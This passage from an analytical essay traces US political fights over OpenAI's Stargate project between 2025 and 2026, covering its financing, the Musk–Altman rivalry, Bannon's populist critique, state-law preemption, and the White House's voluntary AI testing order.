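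A Republican close to the White House told Politico that Trump's staff were "furious". *Trump staffers are reportedly 'furious' with Elon Musk* (Nolan, 2025) also relays a Trump ally's complaint that "the president doesn't have any leverage over him". The New Republic's *Elon Musk is Already Driving White House Aides Nuts* repeats a White House official's remark that Musk had "very much" got ahead of himself. All three sources spoke anonymously to Politico, so the repetition across several outlets adds little evidence. The anger is believable, since staff had just organised the event that Musk was disparaging, but it had no visible effect and Musk kept his job.

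Altman's position was still insecure in March 2025, when he planned a fundraiser for Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and sharp critic of Trump. The Washington Examiner's *White House seethes over 'stab in the back'* quotes a Trump associate who accused Altman of telling Trump "one thing to his face and another behind his back". Trump's team had put Stargate at the top of its list of achievements from the first 100 hours, and some members now regretted it. There is no sign that Musk prompted this complaint about Altman's loyalty.

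Trump didn't act on that complaint either. Altman dined at Mar-a-Lago the same month. In May the administration and OpenAI prepared to announce a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the next step in the Stargate partnership. When Musk heard that Altman would stand beside the president again, he complained to Trump's aides and to G42, the local partner, so persistently that aides pulled Trump out of a meeting to deal with it. The White House agreed to keep American officials away from the announcement and to delay it by a week, but the deal went ahead.

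Musk announced he was leaving the White House shortly after the Journal reported this on 28 May, and within weeks he was calling for Trump's impeachment over other matters. In June Trump introduced Altman to donors at his New Jersey golf club as "a very brilliant man", and added, "I hope he's right about AI." On 4 July Altman said he was "politically homeless" and no longer a Democrat. Bannon had promised to drive Musk out by Inauguration Day, but Musk's quarrels with Trump did more to remove him than anything Bannon said, and Altman benefited most from his departure.

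### Whether the partners had the money

The partners did not have $500 billion on hand, and had said only that they intended to invest that much. It is fairer to test Musk's claim against the $100 billion they promised to start spending immediately.

To finance a large data centre, developers usually put in some of their own money, called equity, and find a tenant who promises to pay rent for many years. Lenders then advance the rest, secured by the building and the promised rent, and the developers repeat the process at the next site. A company in this business "has the money" when it has enough equity and lenders who trust the tenant to pay.

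If the four investors added nothing to their combined reported stakes of $52 billion, lenders or new investors would have had to supply about 90 per cent of the full $500 billion. Lenders would also have relied heavily on one tenant, OpenAI, which was losing money, and much of their collateral would have been chips that lose value quickly.

The pace was also a difficulty. Spending $500 billion in four years means an average of $125 billion a year, while Microsoft, a very profitable company with an established cloud business, was spending $80 billion.

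Even the $52 billion was only partly secured. *Sam Altman has 'changed his perspective' on Trump* (Nolan, 2025) reports that SoftBank had about $30 billion in cash, enough to cover its reported $19 billion. OpenAI's $19 billion was harder to explain, because it exceeded the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had invested in the company (Meyer, 2025, *Elon Musk fumes as Trump's Stargate AI announcement elevates arch-rival Sam Altman*). A post relayed in *Stargate AI-1* gives a lower figure of $15 billion each and quotes an unnamed source who said that the partners "don't have the money committed".

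The best reply to Musk came from a source familiar with the project, who told The Hill that SoftBank was ready to deploy $100 billion immediately. That figure included equity from the other partners, money from co-investors, and debt, so the source was in effect saying that SoftBank could raise the money. That may have been true, but it does not refute Musk's first sentence, because the partners did not have the money in hand on 21 January 2025.

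Whether his second sentence was true depends on what he meant by "secured". He was wrong if he meant cash that SoftBank could use, because it had about $30 billion, but he may have been right if he meant money that SoftBank had contractually committed to Stargate. The question of committed money can't be settled, because the $19 billion figure came from anonymous sources, SoftBank declined to comment on Musk's claim, and Musk never produced his evidence.

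Musk also implied that the project was hollow, but events over the next two years contradicted him. The Abilene site was operating by July 2026 at an estimated cost of $31.2 billion. That estimate doesn't show how much SoftBank paid, but the site did get funded. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus, with more than eight times Abilene's planned capacity, from SoftBank's energy company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The lease commits OpenAI to renting the campus, most of which would still have to be built.

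Oracle became at least as important to the financing as SoftBank. In November 2026, after raising more money at the start of the month, it said it had all the funding it needed for its current round of investment, including its contract to build for OpenAI. Part of that funding came from its suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026), a Russian trade report based on Data Center Dynamics. Oracle also owns the chips OpenAI uses at a Stargate site in New Mexico, which was still under construction in September 2026. Epoch AI projects in *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* that by the end of 2028 the site will have computing power equal to about 5.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard unit for comparing AI data centres.

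Trump had presented Stargate as one new company with $100 billion to spend, but much of the work has gone ahead through separate deals in which one partner borrows or builds and OpenAI pays to use the result. Musk had questioned SoftBank's finances, but by late 2026 the project depended at least as much on Oracle's ability to borrow and OpenAI's ability to pay its bills.

Electricity, the one thing Trump had offered to help with, was a constraint as well as money. A Stargate site in Wisconsin, which the developer Vantage is building for Oracle, may miss its planned start in the second half of 2027 because a regulator hasn't approved the power lines and equipment needed to connect it, according to ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026).

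Spending on the sites does not add up to $500 billion, and it is unclear whether it has reached the first $100 billion. The estimate for Abilene leaves out whatever the partners have spent elsewhere, and the larger campuses are mostly still contracted or under construction. In July 2026, ServerNews relayed an assessment by Data Center Knowledge that the organisers still had to prove they could turn the plan into working infrastructure. The organisers have until January 2029 to spend the $500 billion they said they intended to invest.

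## From DeepSeek to an organised opposition, January 2025 to December 2026

DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released two AI models, V3 and R1, that appeared to rival those of the leading American laboratories at a fraction of the price. Some estimates put the cost of R1 at 3 to 5 per cent of that of OpenAI's newest reasoning model, according to Fortune's *Donald Trump says DeepSeek should be a wake up call* (2025). This gave investors a reason to doubt that anyone needed as many data centres as Stargate planned. On 27 January 2025, six days after Trump announced Stargate, American technology shares fell, and Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies buy, lost about $600 billion of its value.

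Stargate rested on the belief that more computing power produces better AI. DeepSeek had apparently built AI that was nearly as good with less, despite American export controls that should have denied it the best chips. Meyer (2025) wrote in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that the administration looked as surprised as the investors. Trump still called the news "a positive" and hoped American companies could find the "same solution" instead of "spending billions and billions". He did not mention Stargate in the remarks Fortune quotes, but they were awkward for a president who had just promoted a $500 billion plan.

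DeepSeek spent more on V3 than the company's own figure of about $5.6 million, which covered the final training run and left out salaries and earlier experiments. A competitor with more chips could also copy its methods and go further. The episode was therefore poor evidence that Stargate was unnecessary, though it did suggest that American companies could not keep rivals out simply by outspending them.

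### Bannon's case against the companies

Steve Bannon had spent the week of the announcement attacking Musk, and DeepSeek then gave him an argument against the whole industry. *War Room* ran programmes on the subject, and on 31 January *The New York Times* published his long interview with its columnist Ross Douthat, *Steve Bannon on 'Broligarchs' vs. Populism* (2025). "Broligarch", from "bro" and "oligarch", refers to the technology billionaires around Trump.

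Bannon told Douthat that the government had let a few technology companies become monopolies in return for American dominance. He argued that DeepSeek showed they had failed to deliver it, and that they now wanted public help to catch up and build a transhumanist future.

Bannon made the same case soon afterwards at a student conference at Harvard, in an interview published by The Harvard Salient as *An Interview with Steve Bannon*. He said the Justice Department had backed off so that the companies "could save us", but they hadn't. He said they now wanted "a $500 billion bailout" and were arguing that China would control AI if they didn't get it.

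That figure is the same as Stargate's, and Bannon may have meant Stargate, though he didn't name it. If so, he was wrong about the money, which was all to be private. He also complained about a proposed $100 billion Treasury credit line for buying Bitcoin, so his grievance was wider than one project. It dated from the 2008 financial crisis, when his father sold AT&T shares he had held for decades while Washington rescued the banks. Bannon thought people earning $35,000 a year were about to underwrite the rich again.

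His prediction looked more plausible by the end of the year. On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event that a federal "backstop" could help finance AI chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout the next day. Bannon told his audience on 6 November that the industry's "boy geniuses" were "out of control" and that the country had bet its economy on them. The clip in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector* (2025) doesn't show whether Friar prompted his remarks. OpenAI had at least considered public support for the kind of spending Stargate required, but it didn't get any.

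The claim about monopolies fits Google much better than it fits Stargate's partners. Bannon listed Google, Facebook, Amazon and Twitter as companies without competitors, but not OpenAI, SoftBank or Oracle, and OpenAI had several serious rivals. The Justice Department had not simply backed off, either. It sued Google in 2020, during Trump's first term, and a judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

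Bannon's charge of "techno-feudalism" makes more sense as a forecast. He expected ordinary people to depend on a few owners for the systems through which they speak, trade and eventually work, as medieval peasants depended on lords for land. He thought the entry-level office and technology jobs that people usually hold in their twenties would go first. Few of Stargate's critics on the right had talked about automation in January, but Bannon now made it part of the populist case.

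Bannon's argument about transhumanism was also more specific than the usual accusation. He said that AI, robotics, gene editing, quantum computing and chip design were converging on an "enhanced" human being. In his account, perhaps a third of people would accept enhancement willingly. The rest might object on religious grounds but give in so that their children could compete with the enhanced ones. That pressure could arise even if no executive wanted it, so the argument doesn't depend on what anyone in Silicon Valley secretly believes. But it concerns gene editing and implants, which have little to do with a data centre for chatbots. His main example was Musk, whose company puts chips in people's brains, but Musk had tried to discredit Stargate.

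Bannon wanted antitrust enforcement and the break-up of the largest companies, and he told the Harvard students that there would have to be "some regulatory apparatus". But he told Douthat that AI was an arms race, which ruled out slowing down. These positions are compatible if monopoly had made the companies lazy, and DeepSeek, a small firm that had embarrassed much larger ones, gave that argument some support. However, large models need a lot of capital, and breaking up a company such as Google could separate its AI laboratory from the business that pays for it.

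Antitrust is a poor answer to his fear of transhumanism. If a technology is dangerous because competition forces people to adopt it, having ten companies sell it is no better than having one, and may be worse.

Bannon's position on Trump was also unclear. He told Douthat he was "all in" on the president's direction, though by then Trump had praised Altman, offered the Stargate partners help with electricity and rescinded Biden's order on AI safety. Bannon's influence depended on an audience loyal to Trump, so he had good reason to blame only the companies.

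### Andreessen's case

Marc Andreessen drew the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek. On 26 January, the day before the shares fell, he called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that pushed the United States into the space race. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he had argued that the greatest danger from AI was that China would dominate it and use it for authoritarian control. On this view, America had to develop AI and spread it through the economy as fast as possible, and rules that slowed American companies would help China.

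DeepSeek's success is weak evidence for deregulation, because American AI companies had faced few binding federal rules before January 2025 and DeepSeek had nearly caught them anyway. Its success does make delay look riskier, since a leader with a close rival can lose its place quickly.

Like Bannon, Andreessen distrusted large companies that use government to shut out competitors, and he and Horowitz had made that complaint on behalf of startups in 2024. He wanted fewer rules so that new companies could challenge the large ones, while Bannon wanted the government to break them up. They differed most over who would benefit from beating China. Andreessen saw a victory by American companies as a victory for the country, but Bannon thought the owners could win the race and leave most Americans dependent on them.

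### The fights over state laws

In 2025 this disagreement turned into a dispute about preemption, federal action that overrides state laws. Companies that sell AI nationally dislike having to follow many different state rules. Opponents of preemption argued that Congress had passed almost no AI rules, so overriding state laws would leave nothing in their place.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Bannon campaigned against the clause on *War Room*, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed it too. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

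The populists won that vote, but they were weaker than the margin suggests. A compromise between two Republican senators had collapsed the night before, and once the clause was certain to lose, its supporters voted to remove it. Democrats and many Republican governors had also opposed it.

Hawley took the argument to the National Conservatism conference in Washington that September, where he said that Americanism and what he called the transhumanist revolution could not coexist. Rosenberg and Beck had objected to Stargate in very similar terms in January, but there is no evidence that Hawley got the idea from them or that Stargate prompted the speech.

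By November 2025 Republican lawmakers were trying again to preempt enforcement of state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. After Congress again failed to act, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money. The order could discourage states from passing AI laws but couldn't repeal them. Six months later states were increasingly regulating AI regardless, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

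Congress kept returning to the idea of overriding state AI laws. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would do so for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By early December 2026 Trahan had a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would leave stronger state laws in force, according to *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy.

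One link between these fights and Stargate is OpenAI, which asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI rules. The only other link is that the same people took the same sides in both. State laws about chatbots or deepfakes did little to hinder the construction of data centres in Texas.

### Humans First and the letter of May 2026

In January 2026 Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, a reporter for the conservative Daily Signal, told Bannon on *War Room* that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention on AI. Andreessen led the one that wanted faster development, and the other three had united against it (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). The populists still had no organisation devoted to AI.

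In March, Humans First gathered dozens of New Yorkers in a church hall, where Joe Allen of *War Room* represented the MAGA side. One of the organisers was Jeremy Ornstein, known for his work with the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. A month later the group relaunched itself as a movement of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped to organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer said the left and right worked too differently to share an organisation.

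The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traces Humans First to a project of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had funded early on. Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has funded much of the work on AI risk. Some Trump allies therefore called Humans First "astroturf", a big-money campaign posing as a grassroots one. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for several years, that Humans First had separated from it before she joined, and that she had taken none of his money.

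The history is evidence against calling Humans First "grassroots", but it is much weaker evidence that the group's supporters were insincere. Bannon and Allen were attacking the AI companies long before the group existed, and Kremer said she got involved because of stories of chatbots manipulating children. Kremer's critics also had rich people on their side.

On 15 May 2026 the group sent Trump a letter signed by Bannon and more than 60 others. Around three dozen of them were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*, so a sizeable group now shared the religious unease that Rosenberg had voiced about Stargate.

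The signatories asked for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before release. They argued that such models could soon help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets, and compared them to nuclear materials and aircraft, which already need official clearance. They attack "unelected elites" but do not mention Stargate in the passages quoted in Axios' *Scoop* and Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026).

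The demand went well beyond what Bannon had told Douthat, because an approval system can keep a model off the market, whereas breaking up a company changes who owns the model. "This letter takes us next level," Bannon told Axios. The demand also better addressed his fear of the technology itself, but it meant accepting the delays that his talk of an arms race had ruled out. The signatories still praised Trump for "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership".

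### The White House response

Most White House officials thought America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light. Even those who favoured testing had backed away from government approval. But Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, presented a new problem. It was so good at finding ways into computer systems that Anthropic had limited its release. Officials had drafted an order under which companies could choose to give security agencies up to 90 days to examine a model before its release. OpenAI and Anthropic indicated support.

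Trump had invited executives to a signing on Thursday 21 May and called it off while some were travelling. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he said, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had phoned him that day. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Musk and Zuckerberg made similar calls. Sacks feared that the voluntary system would work like a licence in practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory.

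He had a point, since Trump's own allies had asked for a compulsory system that same week. But the risk that voluntary testing could lead to compulsory testing is a reason to reject it only if compulsory testing would be bad, and he relied on the argument about China to show that it would be.

The sides had shifted since January 2025. OpenAI, which Bannon's allies distrusted, was willing to accept some government testing. Musk, who had tried to discredit OpenAI's project, helped to stop the testing.

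Voters seemed closer to Bannon. The day after Trump backed out, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of Republican voters in which 79 per cent wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release and 87 per cent wanted it to have the power to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, and one of its staff, Jason Van Beek, had signed the Humans First letter, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. People also agree more readily to a safety test when nobody mentions what it might cost. The Pew Research Center, which has no stake in the outcome, found in June 2025 that 50 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51 per cent on the Democratic side. Neither poll shows that these people would base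 their vote on the issue.

On 2 June Trump quietly signed a weaker order, which asks companies to share advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes it as a sharp change of direction. The order was a sharp change from Trump's position in January 2025, but it included neither the compulsory testing nor the power to refuse approval that the letter's signatories had asked for. Humans First welcomed the order but warned against relying on "Big Tech extremists" to do the right thing voluntarily.

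Bannon raised a different grievance on his podcast that day. He said AI might be "the number one issue right now" outside Washington, as people across the country protested against data centres. The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*, an AFP report, quotes the political scientist Megan Mullin on why this could matter for Trump, who won 69 per cent of the rural vote in 2024. Many data centres are built in rural areas, where people already feel ignored, and they use a great deal of water and electricity but create few lasting jobs. Mullin saw the roots of a backlash but not yet a strong one.

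In January 2025, Stargate's critics on the right said little about its data centres. Eighteen months later, local people were objecting to the kind of data centres Stargate was set up to build, although the report doesn't connect the protests to any Stargate site.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished the details of its voluntary testing framework in August but still hadn't published them in September. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge what the tests covered. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre were reporting informally to a White House office by November, which raised doubts about the centre's independence. The centre's name now included "Super Intelligence", which Son had promised at the Stargate announcement.

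### Autumn 2026

On 15 September Bannon spoke directly after the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington event organised by the Future of Life Institute. Both men wanted tougher rules and attacked the power of the technology industry, and Bannon said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". They disagreed about China. Sanders called for a treaty to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the entire American industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home (Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

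Bannon's plan is the closest he comes to answering Andreessen. If China depends on American chips and stolen American research, cutting it off would give the United States time to regulate without losing the race. But DeepSeek built R1 under export controls, which is the obvious problem with this plan. Bannon's answer was stricter controls, with "no black marketed chips". That might work if smuggling was the main gap in the controls, but it would do less to counter better methods, which were a large part of DeepSeek's achievement.

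Other conservatives were divided too. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) described a Texas forum that split over regulation. In October, Hawley's "populist push" against AI was exposing a rift among Republicans, according to a Politico report cited in Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026).

The midterm elections in November left Trump weaker, and later that month he quarrelled with his supporters over Nvidia. Jensen Huang had stepped down as the company's chief executive after reports of an affair with a woman whom American authorities accuse of spying for China. On 23 November, after Trump intervened personally with the board, Nvidia announced that Huang would return. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, implied there was no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

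The activist Laura Loomer said the decision would damage national security, and Bannon asked whether Trump had in effect nationalised the company. *MAGA splinters further over Trump's Nvidia shocker* (Scribner, 2026) describes this alongside the movement's other splits that year, over Israel, the Epstein files and the war with Iran. The critics Scribner quotes were angry about China and corruption, and this time they blamed Trump himself. They did not mention Stargate, which Nvidia had joined as a technology partner.
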